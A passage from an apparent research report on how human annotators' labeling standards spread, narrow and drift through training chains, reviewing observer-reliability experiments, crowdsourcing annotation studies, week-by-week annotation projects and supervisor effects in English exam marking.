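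The students worked in eight pairs. Four pairs trained with a graduate student who had 40 hours of experience with the code, and they treated her ratings and explanations as the standard. The other four pairs worked out their own interpretation of the code, while the same trainer sat in but answered no questions about the code. Both groups had seven one-hour sessions and watched the same tapes.

Wildman then measured agreement on new tapes. Students agreed with their own partners at a rate of 0.70 and with students from other pairs in the same training group at 0.62. The gap was not detectably smaller among pairs who had learned from the trainer, even though those pairs had all heard the same explanations and read the same code.

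The two training groups had the same average agreement, 0.66, but students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruption than students who had trained themselves. Their counts also varied less, with a variance of 0.039 against 0.068. If a researcher had sent one group to a classroom where teachers were trying a new method and the other to an ordinary classroom, the difference in training could have looked like an effect of the method, and the researcher could not have detected the mistake from the agreement figures.

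Wildman had no set of correct answers for the tapes, so it is unclear whether the trainer taught her students to notice behavior that the others overlooked or to record too much. More consistent counts do not show which is true, because a shared misreading also makes counts more consistent.

### Agreement that rises while accuracy falls

In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977) had observers work in pairs and compared each observer's records with criterion protocols, which serve the same purpose as gold labels. They gave the pairs different kinds of feedback and tracked both agreement and accuracy.

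| Feedback to the pair | Agreement within the pair | Match with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and match with the criterion | Rose | Rose |
| Agreement only | Rose | Fell |
| None | Fell | Fell |

Pairs who knew only how well they agreed became more alike and less accurate. For example, suppose the fictional annotators Ana and Ben each correctly flagged 10 of the 20 harmful answers in a set of 100, including two that the other missed. A supervisor tells them only that they disagreed on four answers, and each responds by dropping the two flags that the other did not share. They now agree on all 100 answers, and kappa rises from 0.78 to 1. But each catches only 8 harmful answers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

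Ana and Ben could also have resolved the disputes by adopting each other's flags. Each would then have caught 12 harmful answers, and accuracy would have risen to 92%. Agreement is perfect in both cases, so if they are scored only on agreement, they have no reason to prefer the more accurate solution and may well choose the one that takes less work.

Accuracy also fell among pairs who received no feedback, so the experiment does not prove that feedback on agreement causes accuracy to fall. The feedback may only have failed to stop a decline that was already under way. Either way, the risk for a vendor is much the same, because a dashboard that tracks only agreement would show steady improvement while accuracy fell.

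DeMaster and her colleagues also found that observers agreed more with their partners than with members of other pairs, whatever feedback they received. Wildman's students had shown the same pattern. Comparing labels from annotators who do not work together would therefore reveal some local habits that partners cannot see in each other's labels.

### Adapting to a known checker

A reviewer can also change annotators' labels without teaching them anything, if the annotators know who will check their work. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors check the same observers, each using a different version of a standard code. When told which assessor would check their work, the observers adjusted their criteria, and their records consistently matched that assessor's version more closely.

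The labels in such a project depend on who is reviewing that day. Suppose one of the vendor's reviewers counts home remedies as medical advice and another does not. Annotators who know the reviewers' habits can satisfy both, and each reviewer will see high agreement. The client will receive a dataset labeled under two rules and could explain the difference only with a record of who reviewed each batch.

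When observers did not know that anyone was checking, they agreed much less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behavior than either assessor did. That is a systematic error, and newcomers who learned from these records would start with a more lenient standard than the one in the written code.

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, had already found that every observer became less accurate once she believed that nobody could check her work. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, report that the average drop on the first day was 25 percentage points. Inexperience and a long code cannot fully explain the effect. Reid's observers had a median of six hours of training on a code of 33 categories, but Romanczyk and colleagues found an even larger drop among observers who had at least three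 months of training and experience and used only nine categories.

Taplin and Reid tested whether the prospect of a check would prevent coders' accuracy from dropping after training. They trained 18 students to code interactions between mothers and children on videotape, until each student matched the criterion on at least 70% of entries for two days in a row. They then told some students that nobody would check their later work, others that there would be announced checks, and the rest that someone would check a random fifth of their sheets afterward. Accuracy fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session of regular work. It fell in all three groups, and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

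The students who expected random checks did no better, so fear of being checked cannot be the whole explanation. Students also got more help in the training sessions. An experimenter first guided each student through the behavior of two people in a five-minute clip, replaying difficult passages, and then tested her on three other people in the same clip. This guidance stopped once regular work began. A vendor that tests newcomers with gold items at the end of a coaching session may get similarly inflated scores.

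Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, ran two small pilot studies with observers in a preschool. In the first, one pair's agreement fell from 82% during training to 27% the next day, when the two believed they were watching different children. It never rose above 42% over the following nine days. In the second, two other pairs knew that there would be occasional announced checks. They did well on those days and worse on the others. One day all four happened to hear a lecture about an earlier experiment with secret checks. Their agreement rose almost to the training standard that day and fell again the next.

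| Experiment | Observers | Measure | When observers knew of the check | When they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildman | 16 | Agreement with another observer | 68% | 64% |
| Taplin and Reid | 18 | Match with the criterion | 81% | 65% |
| Reid and DeMaster, first study | 2 | Agreement with partner | 82% | 27% |
| Reid and DeMaster, second study | 4 | Agreement with partners | 72% and 76% | 57% to 66% |

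The size of the effect varies too much for any single figure to serve as an estimate for a labeling company, but the direction is the same in every experiment. Observers who reach 76% on a day with an announced check still know the code, so much of the drop on other days must come from lower effort or attention rather than a changed reading of the guideline. More training would not fix that, but hidden checks could measure it.

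Taplin and Reid also found an effect of the trainer. A professor and two graduate assistants each trained six students, and the professor's students matched the criterion less closely than the others. The professor had studied this kind of decline before, and Taplin and Reid suspected that he had somehow conveyed his expectation of it. Their description of the method suggests another explanation, because the two assistants had written the criterion answers, going through the tapes together until they agreed on every entry. Their students, unlike the professor's, therefore learned from the people who had made the answer key. Three trainers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

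### Learners with some access to the original evidence

These experiments have several weaknesses as evidence about a commercial chain. The observer studies were small, and those that report a sample size had between 2 and 18 people. The transmission chains used many more people, and the shell experiment produced similar results when its authors repeated it under a preregistered plan. The small samples therefore cast more doubt on the exact size of the observers' drops than on the finding that chains simplify rules.

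The artificial categories are a more serious problem. Participants have no professional knowledge to apply to gray shells, but a nurse who labels medical advice knows why a delay can be dangerous. If annotators' knowledge matches the guideline's purpose, their expectations could pull a distorted rule back toward its intended meaning. Otherwise, those expectations may pull the rule away from the guideline more strongly than expectations about shells could.

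Learners in the transmission chains also could not check the original rule by rereading a guideline, asking a question or looking at the first person's training examples. Wildman's students had a written code and still developed differences between pairs, so a written code alone does not guarantee that people will interpret it the same way. But their code was stable and they were only one step away from it, so the study is a weak test of a guideline's effect over many tiers. Chains in which every learner sees some of the original evidence are a more direct test.

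Whalen and colleagues tested their model of such chains with 927 people. Participants had to work out which four of eight blocks were "blickets". A machine lit up 90% of the time for a blicket and 10% of the time for any other block. Each participant saw the previous person's verdict on all eight blocks, then watched two, four or six of the blocks being tested on the machine, five times each. Chains had 30 people when each person saw two blocks tested, 15 when each saw four, and 10 when each saw six, so every chain included 60 block tests.

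When each person saw two blocks tested, those who also had a predecessor's verdict made fewer errors than the first person in the chain, who had none, but the improvement soon stopped. With six tested blocks, participants already had enough evidence, and the predecessor's verdict added little. Accuracy also depended on the difficulty of the rule. Participants judged the untested blocks far better than chance when blickets shared a single feature, but no better than chance when the rule depended on all three features at once and each person saw only two tests.

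Sixty tests of eight blocks would have been plenty for one person to work out even the hardest rule. People in the chains could not use all of that evidence, because each participant passed on a conclusion but not the test results behind it. When Beppu and Griffiths had real participants pass on their complete beliefs, the chains reached the right answer, as the theory predicts. For a labeling company, this is a reason to keep the client's own labeled examples and explanations available to every newcomer.

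The blicket experiment had only five chains for each combination of rule and number of tests. Its statistical analysis treated people in the same chain as independent, although they had learned from one another, so the smaller differences in its results are uncertain. The researchers removed 97 people who failed an attention question or misjudged several tested blocks, and did not pass on their answers. The improvement therefore occurred in chains with a quality check between each person and the next.

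In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) gave learners scores instead of examples. In 100 chains of ten people, participants designed a virtual arrowhead to earn as many points as possible. They briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory, then tried four variations and saw each one's score. The researchers varied which width and length scored highest. Another 250 people only copied designs from memory, without scores, which showed the shape people tended to produce by default.

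The scores helped, but the chains did not reach the best design. They stopped improving after the third generation and settled, on average, only about a third of the way from the default shape to the best one. In Thompson and Griffiths's model, this means the default shape influenced each generation about twice as strongly as the scores did. Average scores were 950 when the best design was closest to the default and 856 when it was furthest away.

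The error stopped growing but did not disappear, as the correction formula predicts for learners who get some accurate feedback at every tier. More of the error remained where the best design was unintuitive. The scores came from a computer that applied the true rule every time, which a reviewer who had learned the narrow reading could not do.

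## Crowdsourcing and research annotation: what instructions, examples and feedback pass on

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, typically learn a labeling task from a page of instructions, a few examples and some practice questions with known answers. Researchers can vary these materials and compare the resulting labels. Most of their projects cover only one or two links of a training chain, but they use real labeling tasks, and several can compare the results with experts' labels.

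### An early experiment with training questions

Le, Edmonds and colleagues ran the oldest experiment of this kind, reported in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, to judge results from a retailer's product search. For the query "iphone", for example, a phone was "Matching" and a phone case was "Not Matching". Workers had to pass 20 training questions before they began, and more training questions appeared among the real ones. After each mistake, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it.

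Five groups of workers had the same instructions and pay, but their training questions contained different shares of "Not Matching" products. The test set was the same for all five groups, and 83% of its products were "Not Matching".

| "Not Matching" share in training | Workers' accuracy | "Not Matching" products they recognized | Their "Not Matching" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
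| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The more often workers had seen "Not Matching" in training, the more often they used it. The averages imply that they gave this label to roughly 64% of products in the first group and 75% in the last. The last group was the most accurate, but answering "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83%. That group also wrongly rejected about 37% of the products that should have received another label, compared with about 28% in the group with the balanced training set. When Le and colleagues combined workers' answers by majority vote, the balanced set produced higher accuracy, at 87.7% against 85.0%.

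The mix of training answers changed how workers labeled, even though every answer was correct. In the medical-advice example, a practice set with hardly any harmful answers could teach trainees to expect none. These expectations are part of the prior in Griffiths and Kalish's model, so a vendor can shift the prior without misstating the guideline.

The differences between the groups are imprecise. Only 116 of the 255 workers who came to the task passed the training, leaving 17 to 37 per group. The share of "Off Topic" products in training also varied, from 3% to 19%. Some workers may have remembered earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of products matched.

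### Patterns copied from examples and wording

Researchers also pay crowd workers to write the questions used to test language models. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, collected the instructions for 14 such benchmarks and looked for the most common word pattern in each set of examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of a benchmark's examples and 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote.

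In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions' examples. In the instructions for Quoref, a reading test, four of the 11 examples (36%) asked for a name in the form "What is the name...". Workers used that form in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In other benchmarks, the pattern was less common in the workers' questions. For HotpotQA, it fell from 88% of the examples to 54% of the questions.

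Some of these patterns may be natural ways to ask. "How long", for example, is an obvious start for a question about duration. To check this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. The students used "how long" in 38% of their questions without examples and 68% with them, and the name pattern in 8% and 32%. The examples therefore caused much of the repetition, although ten students are a small sample and may not write as crowd workers do.

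The repetition also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, a language model from 2020, only on questions that followed the pattern. On the six benchmarks where they tested both sizes, the smaller model's F1 score averaged 52.6 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 44.0 on questions without it. The larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions reduced the gap to about five points for the smaller model and one and a half for the larger. Today's models are far larger, so the gap may be smaller still. But a test set that repeats the pattern still covers less of the task than its name implies, whichever model is tested.

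This can happen even if no question in these benchmarks is wrong. Suppose a client asks workers to write risky medical questions for a chatbot and shows them three examples about painkillers. Each question the workers write may be good, but the collection may still contain almost nothing about home remedies. A reviewer who checks the questions one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

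An example can also improve people's work while narrowing it. In *Democratizing AI* (2018), crowd workers proposed questions that a prediction model could answer. When they saw one example, about savings, they asked for a number in 60% of their questions, compared with 25% when they saw none. Raters also judged the questions to be objective more often with the example (68%) than without it (59%).

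A word in a guideline can spread to the people who follow it, and from them to the people they talk to. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied conversations about movies in which trained people played the part of a digital assistant. The assistants' guideline had 324 words, and 20 of them were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening turns. When they did, the users used it in 58% of their first replies.

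Workers might use "like" simply because it is common in conversations about movies, so Hansen and Søgaard also ran a small experiment. They asked 120 crowd workers about a movie preference using the verb "like", "love" or "prefer". The workers tended to answer with the verb they had read.

The effect on models was smaller than you would expect from the headline figures. A model trained on the conversations to detect preferences lost 5.3 points of F1 when the researchers replaced "like" in the test sentences with "am out of this world passionate about", but only 0.3 points when they replaced it with "love". Its score was 13.2 points lower on Reddit comments. Training on data with more varied verbs recovered only 1.6 of those points, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the difference between speech and written comments.

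The order of instructions also had a limited effect. In a second dataset, of conversations about movie tickets, Hansen and Søgaard compared two versions of a guideline. People named the movie before the city in 75% of conversations under the version that listed the movie first, and in 57% under the other. But they named the movie before the theater almost equally often under both (88% and 86%), apparently because habits of speech influenced them more than the guideline did.

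### Examples that mark the boundary of a rule

Leaving out examples would prevent this copying but usually make labels worse. In *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), crowd workers on six labeling tasks were almost always more accurate with examples than without. Ambiguous examples helped more than randomly chosen ones, presumably because they show where a category ends. For the medical-advice line, an ambiguous example would be honey for a child with a stiff neck rather than an extreme overdose.

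Surprisingly, workers in the same experiments who saw only the name of a tricky concept did better than those who saw the name with one example image. The researchers suggest choosing a more representative image or showing several. A single image may have narrowed workers' understanding of the concept, as the trainer's painkiller example did.

A project can also supply new examples throughout the work. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers mark the participants, treatments and outcomes in sentences from medical studies. Next to each sentence, workers saw similar sentences that experts had already labeled. Their average kappa with the experts was 0.68, much higher than in a comparison group without these examples. In the correction formula, this resembles a large weight on the authors' own examples at every step, as long as the expert labels cover the hard cases.

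Gold questions are less useful if they only screen workers. *Cicero* (2018), which describes a system in which crowd workers argue about answers, found that removing workers with poor scores on gold questions did not teach the others the rules. The study switched to a quiz that introduced each rule, asked a question about it and gave feedback on the answer.

### Assessors who discuss their disagreements

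In *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment*, Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov (2015) tested whether agreement can serve as a measure of accuracy when annotators talk to one another. The researchers, who worked at the search company Yandex, turned the grading of search results into a game for 98 people in six groups. Each result also had a grade from a volunteer who knew the topic.

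In the standard game, two assessors independently graded the same three web pages on a six-point scale and then compared grades. If their grades for a page differed, they discussed it and tried to agree on one. If they could not, they called in a referee, who was the free player with the most agreements so far. After eight rounds, prizes went to the player who had agreed most often and to the most accurate player. Five groups played variants of this game.

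| Group | Correlation between agreement and accuracy | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy of final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 0.42 | 43.5% | 53.6% |
| Told only to maximize agreement | 0.23 | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| No discussion | 0.64 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Experienced assessors | 0.47 | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Three assessors per page | 0.72 | 45.4% | 53.3% |
| Expert moderators as referees | 0.36 | 41.9% | 51.6% |

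The correlation measures whether the assessors in a group who agreed most with others were also the most accurate. It was weakest in the group whose players had a reason to agree regardless of accuracy. The researchers had also asked two people in that group to spread the idea of giving every page the same grade. Some players admitted afterward that they had tried to predict their partner's grade. DeMaster and her colleagues had seen something similar in observers whose only feedback was about agreement.

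Most groups had 16 people, so these correlations are very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.42 in the standard game runs from about −0.1 to 0.76. The ranking of the groups could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Discussion improved the final grades in the standard game by ten percentage points. Megorskaya and colleagues conclude that it also trains newcomers, but their figures barely support this. If people had learned from earlier discussions, their first, independent grades should have been better than those of people who never discussed anything, but the difference was only about one percentage point. Discussion seems to have corrected grades for the pages discussed without much improving grades for later pages, at least within eight rounds.

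The experienced assessors agreed with their partners on 62% of pages, compared with 48% for the beginners in the standard game. They were also more accurate, but this difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. Years of work under the same guideline may have brought their grades closer to each other than to the topic experts', though the topic experts could also have been wrong.

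Players in the group with expert moderators called for a referee on 36% of pages, compared with 21% in the standard game, and their final grades were no better. According to Megorskaya and colleagues, these players stopped working out hard cases and waited for the answer.

They recommend using agreement as the main measure of quality, with enough accuracy checks to keep assessors careful. They also suggest that newcomers can learn mostly from one another, which would save writing a detailed guideline. The game did not test this advice over successive generations of staff, because players had no chance to train replacements, so a shared misreading had no time to spread.

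### When crowd workers learn from peers

Other experiments measured what workers could do after learning from their peers. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), workers searched the web to answer difficult questions. This is not labeling, but each question had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure learning directly. Each of the five groups began with 362 to 397 workers.

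| Training | Correct answers afterward | Workers who finished every task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% |
| Solving two practice questions | 54% | 19% |
| Solving two, then seeing an expert's solution | 51% | 19% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% |

In an experiment by Doroudi and colleagues, workers who checked a random selection of their peers' solutions, good and bad, did better than workers without training but worse than those who read expert solutions. In a second experiment, the researchers showed only peer solutions above a minimum length. Workers learned more from checking these than from reading expert solutions.

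Filtering peers' work by length, a crude test that required no expert knowledge, was therefore enough to make peers better teachers than experts. Length is a plausible sign of quality in this task because workers had to write down every step of their search. But it doesn't measure correctness, so the same filter would pass a long explanation of why home remedies are harmless.

The many dropouts complicate the comparison, because training can raise a group's average just by driving away less determined workers. The most reliable result is that workers who read expert solutions did better than those who had no training, since about the same share of workers finished in both groups.

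*Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016) used a task closer to labeling. Crowd workers looked at photographs of meals and identified which ingredients supplied protein, fat, carbohydrate or fiber, with a dietitian's answers as the standard. Workers who saw the dietitian's answers with explanations after each meal improved the most. Those who saw how many others had chosen each answer also improved, but less. Direct criticism from peers, with explanations of supposed errors, had no measurable benefit.

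Seeing the spread of answers may have helped because the workers had labeled the meals separately, so some of their errors would have cancelled out. The benefit would probably be smaller among staff all trained by the same team lead. Even separate answers can err in the same direction, because most crowd workers share the common beliefs of the general public.

*Working in Pairs* (2018) cites other work in which workers labeled more accurately after seeing their peers' arguments. But in the successful experiments, the peers' answers came from outside any training chain, or a filter had removed some of the weaker ones.

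### Three projects that followed annotators over time

The experiments so far lasted for a single task or game. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 measured how labels changed over weeks.

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a project that labeled internet memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. Two companies did the work, and the larger team labeled 9,000 memes. Two annotators labeled each meme separately, then agreed on the final labels with a colleague called the consolidator. Every week an expert in argumentation relabeled about 100 finished memes and met the team to discuss its errors.

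From week to week, agreement between the annotators did not correlate significantly with how closely their labels matched the expert's, although with only 13 weeks of data, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. Discussions with the consolidator brought the labels closer to the expert's. Individual annotators had an average kappa with the expert of 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the week, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the final labels. If the expert could see the final labels while checking them, that may have inflated the second range.

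The expert found 1,102 techniques that the teams had missed, 706 that they had wrongly reported and 193 that they had labelled as a different technique in the same words. In the larger team, errors were significantly less common in weeks 3 and 4, and over the rest of the project, than in week 1. The number of wrongly reported techniques tended to rise suddenly and then drop after a feedback meeting. Missed techniques declined less and kept recurring.

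Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators assign wrong labels because they misunderstand definitions, which an expert can explain, but that they miss labels also because of overload, lapses of attention and personal interpretation. In their study, even weekly feedback from an expert did not eliminate missed labels, which are the kind of error the fictional vendor's team makes when it fails to flag home remedies.

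The project had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement. The mix of memes also changed from week to week. The team's labels moved toward the judgment of a single expert, whose own labels colleagues had checked only informally.

To decide how often an expert should step in, Bassi and colleagues propose a model of learning. If annotators have an error rate p and the expert shows them Z errors, the new error rate is

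p / (1 + b × Z)

where b measures how fast they learn. With the value of b in their worked example, 0.00046, a meeting about 100 errors would cut the error rate by about 4%. In this model errors can only become rarer, whereas in the report's correction formula each tier also adds new ones. The actual error rates fell overall but jumped at the seventh and eleventh checks, so the project's own data call for a model in which errors can also grow.

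In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 annotators look for 20 techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Across all annotators, the repeated sets covered 150 dialogues.

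In the second set of labels, annotators kept only 65% of their original choices on average, though the total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. They used "Liking" 25% less and "Labeling", where a speaker attaches a label to someone, 46% more. Agreement between annotators rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their certainty about their answers rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, and they worked faster.

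Markiewicz and colleagues read these changes as a sign of growing competence, especially among the experts, who also wrote fuller descriptions of the speakers' intentions and the likely consequences. But the study had no gold labels, and annotators who drift can also become faster and more confident. Those who switched from "Liking" to "Labeling" may have understood the definitions better or picked up a habit. Some changes may be noise, because people rarely repeat all their answers on a subjective task, even after a short break.

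A test with AI models slightly favors the idea of learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 saw 30 labeled dialogues as examples, then labeled dialogues from the middle of the project. Its labels overlapped with the annotators' by 0.536 when the examples carried the second set of labels and by 0.521 when they carried the first. But the same annotators had labeled the middle dialogues. If they had developed shared habits by then, the second set would be better examples of those habits, whether or not the habits were correct. A question-and-answer session right after the first 30 dialogues could also account for some of the change, since the middle and final labels both came after it.

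Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had timestamps for every label in the project they describe in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. They had a written guideline and practiced on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements. They then labeled seven batches on their own schedules, and the software did not show them each other's labels.

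Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance, so it is not directly comparable with Cohen's. Agreement was also closely related to the time between the first and last students' labels for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
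| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and judge borderline cases alike, and they recommend labeling each batch within a fixed period. But the time gaps between the student annotators grew during the project, from less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last. This makes the effect of the gaps hard to separate from fatigue, gradual changes in the students' standards, or the end-of-term deadlines that coincided with the later batches. Two of the students also gave the same label to longer and longer runs of tweets, which suggests they were paying less attention.

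A kappa of 0.98 is also remarkably high for a task in which the line between "negative" and "neutral" was often unclear. For 901 tweets, all three annotators gave their labels within a minute of one another, so they may well have been sitting together. The timestamps can't show whether they discussed the tweets, but if they did, their agreement is weak evidence that three independent readers would have chosen the same labels, and 0.65 may be the more accurate measure of agreement.

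### Separating learning from drift

Labels change over time both when annotators learn to follow the guideline more closely and when they drift away from it. To tell the two apart, researchers need labels from outside the training chain and measurements at more than one time. They also need a comparison group to work out the cause.

| Study | Outside standard | Comparison | Can it tell learning from drift? |
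|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Retailer's experts | Five training sets | It shows the effect of training but not later change |
| Megorskaya and colleagues | Topic experts | Six versions of a game | Partly, over eight rounds |
| Doroudi and colleagues | Correct answers | Five kinds of training | Yes, for the period right after training |
| Mamykina and colleagues | Dietitian | Groups with and without feedback | Yes, within one short task |
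| Bassi and colleagues | Argumentation expert | Week by week, without a control group | Yes, relative to that expert, but not the cause |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | None | Same texts before and after | No |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | None | Seven batches of different tweets | No |

Of the three long projects, only the one on memes can show whether label accuracy rose or fell. If its expert had been a senior annotator from the same company who shared the team's blind spots, the figures might have improved just as much while the labels followed the guideline less closely.

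A deliberate revision of the guideline can also look like drift. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) refined their guideline while two annotators were marking medical terms in 317 abstracts about prion diseases. After the annotators settled their disagreements on the last 70 abstracts, they applied the decisions to the earlier abstracts as well. Comparing the first labels with the published ones would therefore show systematic changes that were all intended. Updating the earlier labels also kept the dataset from mixing two versions of the guideline.

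Errors could be either worse or better in commercial chains than in these projects. Crowd workers normally read the requester's own instructions, so misreadings have fewer chances to enter and spread than in a vendor's chain. But vendors can keep people for months and correct them in person, which few crowdsourcing projects can do. The results about examples apply best to commercial chains, because a trainer who picks three examples for a new team faces the same problem as a researcher who picks three for a web page. The results about peer teaching are less certain to apply, since none of these experiments had newly trained workers train others.

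## Exam marking in England: measurements from a three-tier hierarchy

Every summer, exam boards in England hire teachers to mark essays and other written answers, and train them in a hierarchy much like a labeling company's. The main exams are GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, at about 18. In summer 2025, according to Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator, about 73,000 examiner contracts covered more than 17 million scripts (a script is one student's answers to one paper). Examiners at a higher tier routinely re-mark some of these scripts, so the boards' records contain comparisons between tiers that are missing for commercial labeling.

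Meadows and Billington describe the hierarchy in a 2005 review of research on marking. The principal examiner for a paper writes the questions and drafts the mark scheme, the equivalent of a labeling guideline. After the exam, the principal examiner marks a selection of scripts to set that year's standard (Elliott, 2017) and then finalizes the mark scheme. The supervisors, whom the boards call team leaders, learn the scheme from the principal examiner and can suggest changes. Ordinary examiners learn it at a "standardization" meeting, and each supervisor then monitors a team of them. The system is based on the assumption that a more senior examiner's mark is more likely to be right.

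Errors have fewer chances to grow in exam marking than in many commercial labeling chains, because every examiner has the mark scheme, most are experienced teachers of the subject, and the process starts again each year with a new paper. If supervisors still influence their teams' accuracy under these conditions, a vendor whose annotators never meet the people who wrote the guideline should expect a similar influence.

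### Two sets of checks on the same examiners

In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) analyzed A-level marking from 2003 at the exam board AQA. The records cover 22 question papers, 5,500 checks and 567 examiners in 110 teams. Training took one day per paper. The principal examiner gave a talk, then each team of about five met with its supervisor to discuss example scripts that carried the principal examiner's marks.

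Each examiner then sent the supervisor ten marked scripts. Five were photocopies, the same for everyone on that paper, and the principal examiner had already set the correct marks for them. The other five were originals chosen by the examiner, and the supervisor decided the correct marks for these while looking at the examiner's marks. Each examiner can therefore be compared both with the principal examiner, at the top of the hierarchy, and with the supervisor, who did the training.

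Baird and colleagues measured error as the difference between the examiner's mark and the correct one, in either direction, as a percentage of the paper's maximum mark. Being one mark off on a 20-mark paper is an error of 5%. The average error was 4.3% against the principal examiners' marks and 3.2% against the supervisors'. Error also depended on the mark scheme. Against either standard, average errors ranged from 2.4% to 9.8% on papers where examiners made one overall judgment of an answer, and from 1.1% to 3.4% on papers where they gave marks for separate elements.

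After allowing for the type of mark scheme, Baird and colleagues divided the remaining variance, or spread, in marking error into parts for papers, teams, individual examiners and scripts. They used the logarithm of the error, so each part describes how many times larger some errors are than others.

| Source of variation | Variance, principal examiner sets the mark | Share | Variance, supervisor sets the mark | Share |
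|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question paper | 0.106 | 7% | 0.053 | 4% |
| Team | 0.224 | 16% | 0.103 | 8% |
| Individual examiner | 0.082 | 6% | 0.157 | 12% |
| Script | 0.026 | 2% | not measurable | |
| Everything else | 0.998 | 69% | 1.043 | 77% |

When marks were compared with the principal examiners' marks, the team accounted for 16% of the unexplained variance and the individual marker for 6%. On papers with an overall judgment, the typical error was about 2.7% of the maximum mark. The model's figures imply a typical error of about 4.6% in a team one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 1.5% in one that much more accurate. For individual markers within an average team, the range is narrower, from 3.7% to 1.9%.

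Most of the variance (69%) reflects how a particular examiner responded to a particular script, rather than consistent differences between teams or individual examiners. Averaging over 100 scripts reduces this leftover variance to a hundredth of its size but doesn't reduce the team variance.

The records cover five scripts per examiner and about five examiners per team, too few to identify unusual teams with much confidence. Most teams were statistically indistinguishable from the middle one, and so were nearly all individual examiners. A vendor that ranks its annotators on five gold items each would have the same problem.

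### Why supervisors' checks hide supervisors' influence

When supervisors set the correct marks, the variance between teams fell from 0.224 to 0.103, and the variance between individuals rose from 0.082 to 0.157. The following invented example shows how the variance between teams could fall.

The principal examiner would give an essay 30 marks out of 50. Supervisor A reads the mark scheme too generously and would give it 34, and an examiner on A's team gives it 35. Supervisor B shares the principal examiner's standard, and an examiner on B's team gives it 31.

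| | Error against the principal examiner | Error against the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner on team A | 35 − 30 = 5 | 35 − 34 = 1 |
| Examiner on team B | 31 − 30 = 1 | 31 − 30 = 1 |

Supervisor A's generosity cancels out, just as a shared trainer's error does when a vendor compares two teams. The teams look equally accurate, and the average error looks smaller than it is.

Team and individual variance together came to 0.306 using the principal examiners' marks and 0.260 using the supervisors' checks, but the team's share of that total fell from 73% to 40%. A manager who saw only the supervisors' checks would therefore conclude that most of the lasting differences were personal. The manager might then wrongly blame individuals and retrain or dismiss them, since the board could end an examiner's employment at this stage. The principal examiners' marks give a reason to look first at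 how the teams learned the mark scheme.

Cancellation does not clearly explain why individual examiners should look more different from one another. Baird and colleagues suggest that supervisors exaggerated the differences between examiners because they were trying to tell good ones from weak ones. Suppose two examiners are both four marks too generous. A supervisor who trusts the first may accept most of that examiner's mark and record an error of one, but re-mark the second examiner's script from scratch and record an error of four.

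### How well the 2003 records support this explanation

The evidence that teams differed is stronger than the evidence about why. Everyone marking a given exam paper marked the same five photocopied scripts, and the supervisors did not set the correct marks for them. So neither the choice of scripts nor seeing an earlier mark can explain why some teams marked these scripts more accurately. Baird and colleagues conclude that supervisors created their own "scoring cultures" during the discussions on training day.

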